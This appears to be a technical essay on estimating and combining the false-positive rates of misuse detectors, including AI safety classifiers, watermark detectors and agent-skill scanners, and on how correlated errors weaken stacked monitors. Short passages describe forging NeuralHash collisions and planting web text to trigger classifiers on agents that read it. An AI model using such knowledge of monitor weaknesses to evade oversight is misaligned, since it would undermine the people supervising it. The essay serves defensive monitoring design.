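Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of misuse with an FPR of 0.1%, so an alarm from either has a likelihood ratio of 900. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, one alarm raises the chance of misuse to 0.9%, and alarms from both raise it to 89%. Adding the base-10 logarithms of the prior odds and the two likelihood ratios gives −5 + 2.954 + 2.954 = 0.908, or odds of about 8.1 to 1. If one detector fires and the other does not, the missing alarm divides the odds by about ten, and the chance of misuse is only 0.09% (own calculation). An operator who counts alarms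 but ignores the detectors that did not fire therefore overstates the evidence.

Multiplication is correct only if the signals are conditionally independent, both among misuse cases and among benign ones. The signals should be correlated in traffic as a whole, since both respond to misuse, and this does not make multiplication wrong. Dependence among misuse cases also has little effect for detectors like these, because two detectors that each catch 90% of misuse must both fire on between 80% and 90% of it, and independence gives 81%. Dependence among benign cases can have a much larger effect. If each detector fires on one in 1,000 benign cases, independence gives a joint rate of one in a million, but the true rate can be up to 1,000 times higher.

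### Signals that have never raised a false alarm

A detector that raised no false alarms in its test has an observed FPR of zero. Dividing the detection rate by zero would give an infinite likelihood ratio, as though a single alarm proved misuse. The tester should instead divide a lower bound on the detection rate by an upper bound on the FPR.

After 1,000 benign cases without an alarm, the upper bound on the FPR is 0.3%. If the detector catches at least 90% of misuse, its likelihood ratio is at least 0.9 / 0.003, or about 300. If the 90% was measured, say by catching 90 of 100 misuse cases, the tester can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each bound. The detection rate is then at least 82%, the FPR at most 0.37%, and the ratio at least about 220 (own calculation).

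If two such detectors are independent, their combined ratio is about 90,000, and alarms from both would mean a 47% chance of misuse at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. If they always fire together, the combined ratio is 300 and the chance is 0.3% (own calculations). The test cannot show which figure is right, because neither detector fired on a benign case, so there are no false alarms to compare.

The figure of 90,000 is cautious if independence holds, because it puts both FPRs at their upper bounds. Bounding their product directly gives a ratio of about 360,000 (own calculation), which is four times as large. The assumption of independence matters more, because it changes the answer by a factor of at least 300.

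### How much a small correlation matters

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use an identity for the chance that two safeguards fail on the same input. It holds for any two yes-or-no events, so it also gives the rate at which two detectors both fire on a benign case:

joint FPR = f₁f₂ + ρ · √(f₁(1 − f₁) · f₂(1 − f₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their alarms on benign cases. The table applies it to two detectors with an FPR of 0.1% each that jointly catch 81% of misuse (own calculation):

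| Correlation of false alarms | Both fire on a benign case | Likelihood ratio | Precision if 1 in 100,000 is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 810,000 | 89% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 405,000 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 74,000 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 8,000 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 810 | 0.8% |

When two detectors each have an FPR of 0.1%, a correlation of 0.1, which is weak by the standards of most fields, raises their joint rate about a hundredfold. For detectors with the same low FPR, the correlation is roughly the share of one detector's false alarms that the other repeats. At 0.1, each repeats about 10% of the other's false alarms, compared with 0.1% under independence.

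The correlation between two detectors' false alarms can be low even when one detector repeats all of the other's. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the coefficient cannot reach 1 unless both rates are equal. If one detector has an FPR of 1%, the other has an FPR of 0.01%, and the first flags every benign case that the second flags, the correlation is only 0.1 (own calculation). The share of one detector's false alarms that the other repeats is easier to interpret.

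Without any assumption about how the two detectors' false positives are related, the rate at which both flag benign inputs can be as high as the lower of their two FPRs. A tester who assumes this worst case therefore can't claim a lower FPR for the combination than for the better detector alone.

### Why detectors make the same mistakes

Two detectors can overlap even if neither influences the other. Suppose both raise false alarms only on conversations about weapons, toxins and hacking, which make up 1% of benign traffic. Each fires on 10% of these conversations, so each has an overall FPR of 0.1%. If their alarms are independent within this group, they fire together on 1% of it, or 1 in 10,000 benign conversations. In general, if all false alarms come from a share w of benign traffic and are independent there, the joint rate is

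f₁f₂ / w.

When w is 100%, the joint rate is 1 in 1,000,000, the same as if the detectors were independent. When w is 0.1%, both detectors fire on every conversation in the group, and the joint rate is 1 in 1,000, the worst case (own calculation).

Language models that estimate quantities show the same pattern. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), repeated estimates from one model were almost uncorrelated once its average error on each question was subtracted. But the average errors of different models on the same questions correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme questions. The questions caused this shared error, and models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than other models.

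Trigger words are an obvious shared cause of false positives in misuse classifiers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests of several safety classifiers on NotInject, a collection of benign prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection. Between prompts with one trigger word and those with three, the share flagged rose from 1.8% to 10.6% for Granite, from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard, and from 0% to 2.7% for Llama Guard 4. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts. These rates do not show how often the classifiers flagged the same prompt, but false positives overlap more often when classifiers' rates rise together, even if the errors are otherwise unrelated.

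Shire and Kim's false-positive rates allow a rough estimate of the effect. If public hard negatives made up 10% of benign traffic, their word-frequency detector and DeBERTa would both fire on a benign prompt about four times as often as multiplying their overall false-positive rates would predict, even if their false alarms were independent within each kind of prompt (own calculation).

Shared training data can have the same effect, and detectors from different companies may have learned from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came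 from different companies. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

This evidence is indirect, because Kim and colleagues measured which wrong answer the models chose, while a detector can be wrong about a benign case only by flagging it. Their result still suggests that using detectors from different suppliers does little to ensure that they make different mistakes.

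Some users set off many kinds of signal because of who they are. A message classifier, a file scanner and an account activity monitor could all flag the same toxicologist, even though the tools' designs have little in common.

Mislabelled test cases can make two detectors' false positives seem to overlap more than they do. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a small safety classifier, reports that many of its apparent false positives were cases that the benchmark arguably should have labelled unsafe. Two good detectors will both fire on such a case. If one "benign" example in a million is really misuse, the measured joint rate of two independent detectors with FPRs of 0.1% each will roughly double. Testers should therefore first check the labels of any cases where both detectors fire.

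### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers faced this problem with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the programs decides the output. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

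Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

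Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right output in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 expected if the programs had failed independently (own calculation from the published counts). In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

In some pairs, every input that made one program fail also made the other fail. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. The correlation between their failures was only 0.59 because the California program also failed on 613 other inputs (own calculation).

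Knight and Leveson traced some joint failures to subtle errors in geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Neither error came from the specification. One possible explanation they give is that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves common ones. Something similar could happen to classifiers if developers correct the false alarms that stand out and miss those that every detector raises.

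The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some advocates of N-version programming of misrepresenting their work. They had tested one small program and concluded only that redundancy may be less reliable than calculations that assume independence predict, not that it is useless.

A recent repetition supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents that used 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

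Voting still cut failures by a factor of three, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. About two thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if failures had been independent, the average group would have failed only about 0.3 times (own calculation), a reduction by a factor of more than a thousand.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. For misuse classifiers, the equivalent is the policy that defines misuse. Two teams that train detectors on the same vague rule about dual-use chemistry may flag the same harmless questions, even if their models are very different.

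These experiments show that building systems separately is not enough to justify multiplying their error rates. They concern programming errors, however, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how often two classifiers will raise the same false alarm. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. A developer of misuse classifiers usually doesn't need rates that low, and can often measure the joint false-positive rate directly.

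### Running one detector on the other's false alarms

A joint false alarm can occur only where the first detector fires, so the second detector does not have to run on the other benign cases. Suppose detector A raises 1,000 false alarms on a million benign cases. If detector B then flags none of those 1,000, the two detectors fired together on none of the million cases, and the rule of three puts the joint false-positive rate at 3 in a million or less.

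Multiplying two rates gives the same bound. Detector A's FPR is about 0.1%, and detector B also flags at most 0.3% of A's false alarms, so the bound is about 0.1% × 0.3%, or 3 in a million.

This result requires no assumption about independence, and detector B had to run only 1,000 times instead of a million. If the detectors fire together on at least 80% of misuse, alarms from both have a likelihood ratio of at least about 267,000. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, at least 73% of joint alarms would be correct. The table shows how the bound changes if detector B confirms some of the false alarms (own calculation):

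| False alarms from A that B repeats | Upper bound on the joint rate | Precision if 1 in 100,000 is misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,000 | 3.0 in a million | at least 73% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 4.7 in a million | at least 63% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 17 in a million | at least 32% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 118 in a million | at least 6% |

The million cases must be a fair sample of benign traffic, and neither detector can have been trained on them. The second condition is easy to break, because one detector's false alarms are good training examples for another. A developer who has trained a detector on them needs a new set of false alarms for the test.

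A tester who doesn't have a million labelled cases can run both detectors on real traffic in the same order. The share of traffic that both detectors flag is a ceiling on the joint FPR, just as a single detector's flag rate is a ceiling on its own FPR.

Apple's test of 100 million photos produced only three false matches, far too few for this method to support its description of the second hash as independent of NeuralHash. A second hash that repeated none of the three could still repeat up to 63% of all false matches (own calculation). Temporarily lowering the match threshold would produce more near-misses to test, but the second hash may repeat near-misses at a different rate than real false matches.

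### The correlations in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's production system combines a probe of the model's internal activations with an external classifier that reads the conversation. In a summary of the research, Anthropic calls them complementary because each appears to detect things the other misses.

Using red-teaming data, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a small external classifier were less correlated than the scores of two external classifiers. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two detectors put all cases in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Combining the probe with the external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external ones.

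This is good evidence that the probe adds something to detection. However, the comparison used jailbreak attempts, so it does not show that the two detectors' false alarms on benign traffic are independent. They may make some of the same mistakes because the probe learned from part of the external classifiers' training data, with labels from another classifier of the same family.

Even a rank correlation from benign traffic could mislead, because it covers all scores, while false alarms depend only on the highest. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models the errors of language models with a hidden factor U that they share and separate noise ξ_j for each:

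Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j.

Both U and ξ_j are normally distributed. If Z_j were the score of detector j, and each detector fired on the top 0.1% of benign scores, two detectors whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 would both fire on about 1 benign case in 18,000. The rank correlation between their scores would be 0.48.

Suppose instead that 1% of benign conversations concern weapons, toxins or hacking and receive the highest scores from both detectors, while the two detectors' scores are unrelated within that group and among the remaining conversations. The rank correlation would be about 0.03, but the detectors would fire together on 1 case in 10,000 (own calculation). This pair would have almost twice as many joint false alarms as the previous pair, despite its much lower rank correlation.

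The refusal rates that Cunningham and colleagues reported for earlier versions suggest that the two stages overlap considerably on production traffic. The two-stage cascade sent only about 10% of traffic to its second stage, yet its refusal rate was 0.036%, close to the single classifier's 0.038%. If the first stage had chosen that 10% independently of what the second stage would flag, the refusal rate should have fallen to about a tenth of the single classifier's (own calculation). The comparison is rough because the second stage used a newer model and some of the refusals were presumably correct. The overlap is also partly intended, since developers design a first stage to pass on whatever the second would flag.

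None of this affects the production system's flag rate of 0.05%, which covers the complete system. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. A combined score like this requires no assumption of independence if the tester treats the whole system as one classifier.

### Requiring all signals or accepting any

The rule for combining alarms decides whether overlap hurts or helps. The table compares four rules for detectors that each catch 90% of misuse with an FPR of 0.1%. The detection rates assume independence among misuse cases, and the last column shows the highest FPR that any pattern of overlap could produce (own calculation):

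| Alarm rule | Detection rate | FPR if independent | Likelihood ratio if independent | Highest possible FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 0.1% |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.0001% | 810,000 | 0.1% |
| Either of two | 99% | 0.2% | 495 | 0.2% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 0.0003% | 324,000 | 0.15% |

Accepting any alarm adds up the FPRs and subtracts the overlap:

FPR of either = f₁ + f₂ − joint FPR.

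If an alarm from either detector is enough to flag a case, two detectors that flag the same benign cases disturb fewer users than two that flag different ones. Two independent detectors catch more misuse together than either does alone, but an alarm from the pair is weaker evidence of misuse, with a likelihood ratio of 495 compared with 900 for a single detector.

A two-out-of-three vote may be a good compromise if the detectors are independent. In the worst case, every false alarm comes from exactly two of them, and the vote has a higher FPR than a single detector. Voting also helps less when the detectors differ in quality. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote failed when too many of the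 others were wrong on the same question.

Adding up rates from separate tests also assumes that the safeguards behave the same way when combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven safeguards, some of which altered the prompt or the model's answer. From tests of each safeguard alone, they estimated that the stack would refuse 60% of benign prompts, but it refused 83%. An operator whose safeguards alter what later ones receive should therefore test the whole stack on benign prompts.

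### The floor set by a shared error

DNA evidence shows what happens when a precise signal depends on a less reliable step. A laboratory can report a match between a suspect and a crime-scene sample that came from someone else for two reasons. The two people may happen to have the same DNA profile, which has a random match probability r. Or the laboratory may have made a mistake, such as swapping two samples, which has a probability e. If the laboratory always reports a true match, the likelihood ratio is

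L = 1 / (r + e · (1 − r)).

If the random match probability r is one in a billion and the laboratory makes no errors, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of a billion. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 comparisons of different profiles, the ratio falls to about 1,000. At that error rate, a less precise test with r at one in a million would give almost the same ratio, 999 (own calculation).

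The strength of the case after a DNA match depends on the other evidence. If the police already had good reason to suspect someone and the odds were 2 to 1, the match raises the odds to 2,000 to 1. If they found the person by searching a database and the odds were 1 to 1,000, the match raises the odds only to about even. Testing more of the DNA would not help if someone had contaminated the sample before the first test, because every later test would find the same match.

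Misuse classifiers have a similar floor. Let c be the share of benign cases on which a shared cause sets off every detector. A software bug that assigns one user's messages to another account would be such a cause, since every detector would then judge the wrong person. If k detectors otherwise fire independently, each with an FPR of f, all of them fire on a benign case with a probability of

c + (1 − c) · f^k.

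The table assumes a detection rate of 90% and an f of 0.1% for each detector, and compares a shared error on 1 benign case in 100,000 with no shared error (own calculation):

| Detectors that all fire | Likelihood ratio, no shared error | Likelihood ratio, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 890 |
| 2 | 810,000 | 73,600 |
| 3 | 729 million | 72,900 |
| 4 | 656 billion | 65,600 |

With the shared error, requiring a third alarm makes the evidence slightly weaker. It removes almost no false alarms, because nearly all the remaining ones come from the shared cause, but it loses a tenth of the correct alarms. However many detectors fire, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 / c, or 100,000.

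Tests of individual detectors are unlikely to reveal this limit. A shared error on 1 case in 100,000 raises an FPR of 0.1% only to 0.101%, and a sample of 10,000 benign cases has a 90% chance of not containing it (own calculation). Showing that c is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 benign cases on which the detectors never all fire together. Those cases also have to pass through the production software that assigns messages to accounts, or the test will miss errors that arise in that software.

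## Learned classifiers and rule-based detectors

A developer can find a detector's false-positive rate by calculating it from how the detector works, reading the detector's rules to see what will trigger them, or running the detector on examples. Only the last method works for a classifier that learned from data. Simple rules aren't necessarily safer, because a rule that a developer fully understands can still fire on half of all harmless cases.

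### Rates calculated from the design

A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short code, and changing a single pixel of an image almost always produces a completely different code. If the code has 256 bits and behaves like a random number, a database of one million malicious files will match an unrelated file with a probability of 1,000,000 / 2^256, or about 9 × 10⁻⁷² (own calculation). No test could confirm a probability this small, and it covers only accidental matches. If someone adds a harmless file to the database by mistake, the detector will fire on every copy of that file.

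Watermark detectors look for text that a particular AI model wrote, not for misuse, but they offer the best evidence on how well calculated rates hold up. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method with four steps:

1. Before writing each token, the model hashes the previous one and uses the result to start a random number generator.
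2. The generator marks a share γ of the vocabulary as "green".
3. The model raises the scores of the green tokens, so it chooses them more often.
4. The detector, which needs the hash function but not the model, reconstructs the green lists and counts the green tokens.

In text by a writer who does not know the lists, about a share γ of the tokens should be green. If g of T tokens are green, the test statistic is

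z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 for an alarm at z above 4. They did not need a collection of human writing to calculate it. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) explains that the test relies on the randomness of the green lists, so nobody has to describe how all human authors and all other models write.

The calculation treats z as normally distributed, an approximation that *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) notes assumes large samples. In the opening example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 28 of 36 tokens are green where 9 would be expected, and they put the probability of this happening by chance at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The exact binomial probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, nearly 800 times higher. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, the normal approximation gives a false-positive rate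 of 0.003% at z above 4, but the exact rate is about 0.006% for 200 tokens and 0.021% for 25 (own calculation). *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also reports measured rates above those the z-test predicts.

In *ByteMark*, Wang and Li (2026) derive the exact distribution of their test statistic for text of any length, so a threshold can be set without this approximation error. In their experiments, however, they set thresholds from samples of human text.

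Repetition is a more serious problem because it breaks the assumption of independence. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time the name appears. If every pair of tokens in a text occurs four times, the standard deviation of z doubles, and the false-positive rate at a threshold of 4 rises from 0.003% to about 2.3% (own calculation). Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once, and *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) gives a theoretical justification for this.

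### Do the calculated rates hold?

Large tests suggest that calculated false-positive rates hold in practice, at least on ordinary prose. *VOW* (2026) reports 6 false positives in a million texts from C4, a collection of web pages, compared with the 10 expected from the calculated rate of 1 in 100,000. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that measured rates on a million Wikipedia passages stayed close to the calculated ones down to about 1 in 10,000.

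A test on a million texts cannot fully confirm the lowest of these rates. Six false positives in a million give an upper bound of 12 in a million (own calculation), slightly above the calculated rate of 10 in a million. A developer who quotes a rate of one in a billion is relying on the mathematics, and tests can only show whether the assumptions behind it are roughly right.

Those assumptions can fail without producing any false alarms. *TANGO* (2026) presents a watermark for diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right. On natural text its z-score averaged −0.46 instead of 0, because nearby tokens were correlated. This shift made false positives rarer, but an equal shift upwards would have made them about 16 times as common as calculated at a threshold of 4 (own calculation). None of the 500 natural texts triggered an alarm, but the two-sided 95% interval for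 the false-positive rate still extends to 0.74%, over 200 times the calculated rate. The developers noticed the problem only because they checked the scores as well as the alarms.

The false-positive rate also depends on how many tests the operator runs on each text. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that the bound on false positives grows with the number of secret keys the detector tries. With 1,000 keys and a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 per key, about 3% of unmarked texts would match at least one key if the tests were independent (own calculation).

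If a watermark or its detector relies on a trained model, the detector's false-positive rate can no longer be calculated reliably. SynthID-Text, Google's watermark, has two detectors: a z-test and a trained model that estimates the probability that a text carries the watermark. The TextSeal team used the z-test for comparison because the trained detector has no controlled false-positive rate and does not generalize to other kinds of text. *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a watermark that depends on a trained model. According to the paper, the assumption behind its test holds only approximately and is not guaranteed to hold for unfamiliar text.

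### What reading a rule reveals

If a keyword rule flags all messages containing "uranium enrichment" and no others, anyone who reads the rule can predict what it will do, even though no one has calculated its false-positive rate. For example, it will flag a student's essay about the Iran nuclear deal that uses the phrase.

The tester cannot tell from the rule's text how often harmless users write the phrase, but a simple search of old logs is enough to find out. If 40 of a million messages contain the phrase, the rule's false-positive rate on those messages is at most about 0.004%. The tester can also predict that a news story about enrichment will raise the rate. The effect of such a story is harder to predict for a classifier that was not trained on similar stories.

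### A random detector and a fixed one

A calculated rate and a tested rate can also measure different things. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, prove a bound of each kind. They add a "stain" to an image-recognition model so its owner can identify a stolen copy. The stain is an artificial neuron with random weights, which should respond strongly only to a secret trigger image. A false positive occurs when the neuron's response to an ordinary image exceeds a threshold Δ.

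One theorem bounds the probability of a false positive when both the neuron and the image are drawn at random. For a neuron with many inputs, the bound is approximately

V / (d · (Δ − M)²),

where d is the number of inputs, V is the total variance of those inputs across ordinary images, and M is the length of their average vector. The formula requires Δ to be greater than M. More inputs lower the bound if the other quantities stay the same, because a random direction is then less likely to line up with the data.

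This probability is an average over all the neurons the developer might have drawn. If it is 0.01%, as many as one neuron in 100 could have a false-positive rate of 1% while the rest have a rate of zero (own calculation).

The other theorem applies to one fixed neuron. If it fires on n of m independent examples, its false-positive rate is at most

1 − max over ε > 0 of [((m − n)/m − ε) · (1 − 2e^(−2mε²))].

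For 3,000 examples without an alarm, this formula gives 3.6% and the rule of three gives 0.1% (own calculation), so the rule of three is much more useful for a fixed detector. Sutton and colleagues warn that their two bounds are not directly comparable, because each uses a different definition of the false-positive rate.

Like the first theorem, a watermark's calculated false-positive rate describes an average, here over secret keys, but an operator may use the same key for every text. For one calibrated detector with a nominal rate of 1%, *DenMark* (2026) reports that the measured rate averaged about 0.6% across 100 keys, with a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points. No key exceeded 0.98%, so even the worst key tested stayed below the nominal rate.

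A developer can't calculate a comparable average for a learned misuse classifier. Training adjusts the weights to fit the data, so nobody knows what distribution the finished classifier came from. The developer has to test that particular classifier on examples.

### Rules that fire on half of the harmless files

Rules are easier to understand than learned classifiers, but they can have far higher false-positive rates. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGate*, compared scanners for malicious "skills", the add-ons for AI agents that SkillFortify also checks. Their test set held 1,500 harmless files from public repositories and 150 malicious ones written for the purpose. SkillGate first searches a file for 530 suspicious patterns. If it finds any, it sends the surrounding passages to a language model, which makes the decision. The table compares it with two existing scanners and with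 its own components (likelihood ratios are own calculation):

| Detector | Method | False positives | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawVet | 54 hand-written patterns | 756 (50.4%) | 89% | 1.8 |
| SkillScanner, medium severity or above | Rules and program-flow analysis | 261 (17.4%) | 47% | 2.7 |
| SkillScanner, high severity or above | Rules and program-flow analysis | 19 (1.3%) | 7% | 5.3 |
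| SkillGate's patterns alone | 530 patterns | 406 (27.1%) | 90% | 3.3 |
| SkillGate's language model alone | Learned, reads whole files | 26 (1.8%) | 80% | 46 |
| SkillGate | Patterns, then language model | 17 (1.1%) | 77% | 68 |

The two older scanners fired on security-related words in harmless documentation. Most of SkillGate's false positives came from text in base64, an encoding that attackers use to hide commands but that also appears in ordinary code examples. The language model confirmed these alarms when the surrounding text did not make clear that the content was harmless.

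Real malicious files may be harder to detect than the ones in the test. Yang and colleagues also developed SkillGate themselves, but they gave ClawVet and SkillScanner the thresholds that worked best on the test files, which favours those two. At high severity, SkillScanner has almost the same false-positive rate as SkillGate, but it catches only 7% of malicious files.

The rules have two advantages. They give the same verdict every time on the same file, while SkillGate's language model sometimes gives different ones. They also limit the false positives the model can cause, because SkillGate never flags a file that contains none of its patterns. Even a faulty model could not raise SkillGate's false-positive rate on these 1,500 files above 27.1%.

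### Alarms that someone causes on purpose

A false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic covers only accidental false positives, so it doesn't limit how often a detector fires when someone is trying to trigger it. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* recounts an example from 2021. A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted a version of NeuralHash, Apple's image-fingerprinting algorithm, from the company's software. Cory Cornelius then used it to construct two different images with the same fingerprint.

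An attacker could use the same technique to frame someone by sending them harmless-looking images whose fingerprints match entries in Apple's database. This is possible because NeuralHash gives similar images similar fingerprints. The attacker can change an image slightly, check whether its fingerprint has moved closer to the target, and repeat. With a cryptographic hash, the attacker couldn't tell whether a change had brought the fingerprint closer, so matching a 96-bit code would take on the order of 2^95 attempts.

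The attacker also needs a fingerprint from the database, which Apple planned to keep secret, but someone who had one of the original abuse images could calculate its fingerprint. Apple's other defences were the second hash and human review. Educated Guesswork points out that a second hash helps only if images that collide under the first are unlikely to collide under the second. If the second hash were a scrambled version of the first, its codes would look different, but every image forged to match under the first would also match under the second.

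Apple's calculation for 30 accidental matches does not apply when an attacker sends 30 forged images. Misuse classifiers that check everything a model reads may have the same weakness, since someone could put a passage on a web page that triggers the classifier for any user whose AI agent opens it. Keyword rules are even easier to trigger, because the attacker only has to include the keyword.

### When the detector changes

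A test run before a learned classifier is retrained doesn't bound the new version's false-positive rate. Even an update meant to remove false positives, such as Anthropic's August revision of Fable 5's biology classifier, can add new ones elsewhere, because learned classifiers make mistakes on whole topics and styles of wording. A developer who adds a word to a keyword list can find the additional messages it will flag by searching for that word, but has to run a retrained classifier to find which additional messages it flags.

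The detector can also change without its operator's knowledge. Yang and colleagues ran SkillGate three times on the same files over three weeks and counted 7, 24 and 20 false positives. They think the provider may have updated the language model between runs, though the model's randomness also contributed. The run with 7 false positives would have given an upper bound of about 0.9% on the false-positive rate, which is below the 1.6% and 1.3% observed in the other two runs (own calculation).

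Repeating the full test after every update is expensive. A cheaper method is to run both versions on the same traffic and compare their verdicts. The new version's false-positive rate is

new FPR = old FPR + gained − lost,

where "gained" is the share of benign cases that only the new version flags, and "lost" is the share that only the old version flags. The lost share cannot be negative, so

new FPR ≤ old FPR + gained.

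Reviewers therefore have to label only the alarms that the old version did not raise. Suppose the old version passed 300,000 benign cases without an alarm. The developer runs both versions on a million requests, and the new version raises 40 additional alarms, 6 of them false. If each bound is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the old version's FPR is at most 0.0012%, and the share of benign cases that only the new version flags is at most 0.0013%, so the new version's FPR is at most about 0.0025%. A fresh test would need about 118,000 labelled benign cases without an alarm to establish the same bound (own calculation).

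If nobody labels the 40 alarms, the developer can count them all as false, which gives a bound of 0.0067%. Either way, the old bound must still apply to current traffic, so if the mix of users changes, the developer must retest the old version too. The bound also grows with each update, because it doesn't subtract the false alarms that retraining removed. After ten updates like this one, it would be at least 0.014% even if the true rate had never changed (own calculation).

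Reviewers can learn more from the comparison by also labelling the alarms that only the old version raised. If 20 of those were false, compared with 6 of the alarms that only the new version raised, the new version is probably less prone to false alarms. If the two versions were equally prone and the alarms were independent, there would be a 0.5% chance that 6 or fewer of the 26 false alarms came from the new version (own calculation).

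### Pairing a complex component with a simple one

Rules and learned classifiers have different strengths, so a developer might gain something by combining them. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied a similar combination in safety engineering. In one of their examples, the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody claims it is free of faults, but the backup is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have none.

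Let p_A be the probability that the complex component A fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and p_B the probability that the simple component B contains any fault that could make it fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A · p_B.

Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two programs. The multiplication works here because p_B is a different kind of probability:

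1. If B has no fault, it never fails, and neither does the pair.
2. If B has a fault, the calculation assumes the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B has a fault is a fact about B as a whole. It does not make A more or less likely to fail on a particular occasion.

Both components can still fail for a shared reason, such as a mistake in the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for shared causes:

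P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) · p_A · p_B.

In their example, p_A is 1 in 1,000, p_B is 1 in 100 and C is 1 in 100,000, for a total of about 2 in 100,000. In practice these values are judgements, and doubts about one component may affect confidence in the other. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper that Littlewood co-wrote, calls this a remaining problem. One solution is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for p_B, can be 85% sure that their product is below 1 in 100 million.

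For misuse detection, the formula describes missed cases when an alarm from either detector is enough. To reduce false positives, the operator has to require both alarms, and the same three steps then give

joint FPR ≤ f · q,

where f is the learned classifier's FPR and q is the probability that the rule ever fires on a benign case. With f at 0.1% and q at 1%, the result is 1 in 100,000 (own calculation). This figure includes doubt about the rule and is not a rate the operator should expect to observe. There is a 99% chance that the joint rate is zero and a 1% chance that it is as high as 0.1%.

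Keyword rules do not meet the main condition. A developer can ensure that a program finds every occurrence of "uranium enrichment" and nothing else, but some harmless user will eventually write the phrase. That makes q practically 1, so the formula gives no improvement over the classifier alone.

Littlewood and Rushby describe an aircraft monitor with the same flaw. In 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. The monitor treated such a high rate as implausible, and so as a sign of faulty data. It triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to regain control. The monitor worked as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor indicator of a fault.

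A rule that matches exact copies of known malware comes closer to meeting the condition, because a match is almost always what the operator wants to find. But a security researcher may have a legitimate copy, or the database may contain a harmless file. Shared errors, such as assigning a file to the wrong account, belong in C.

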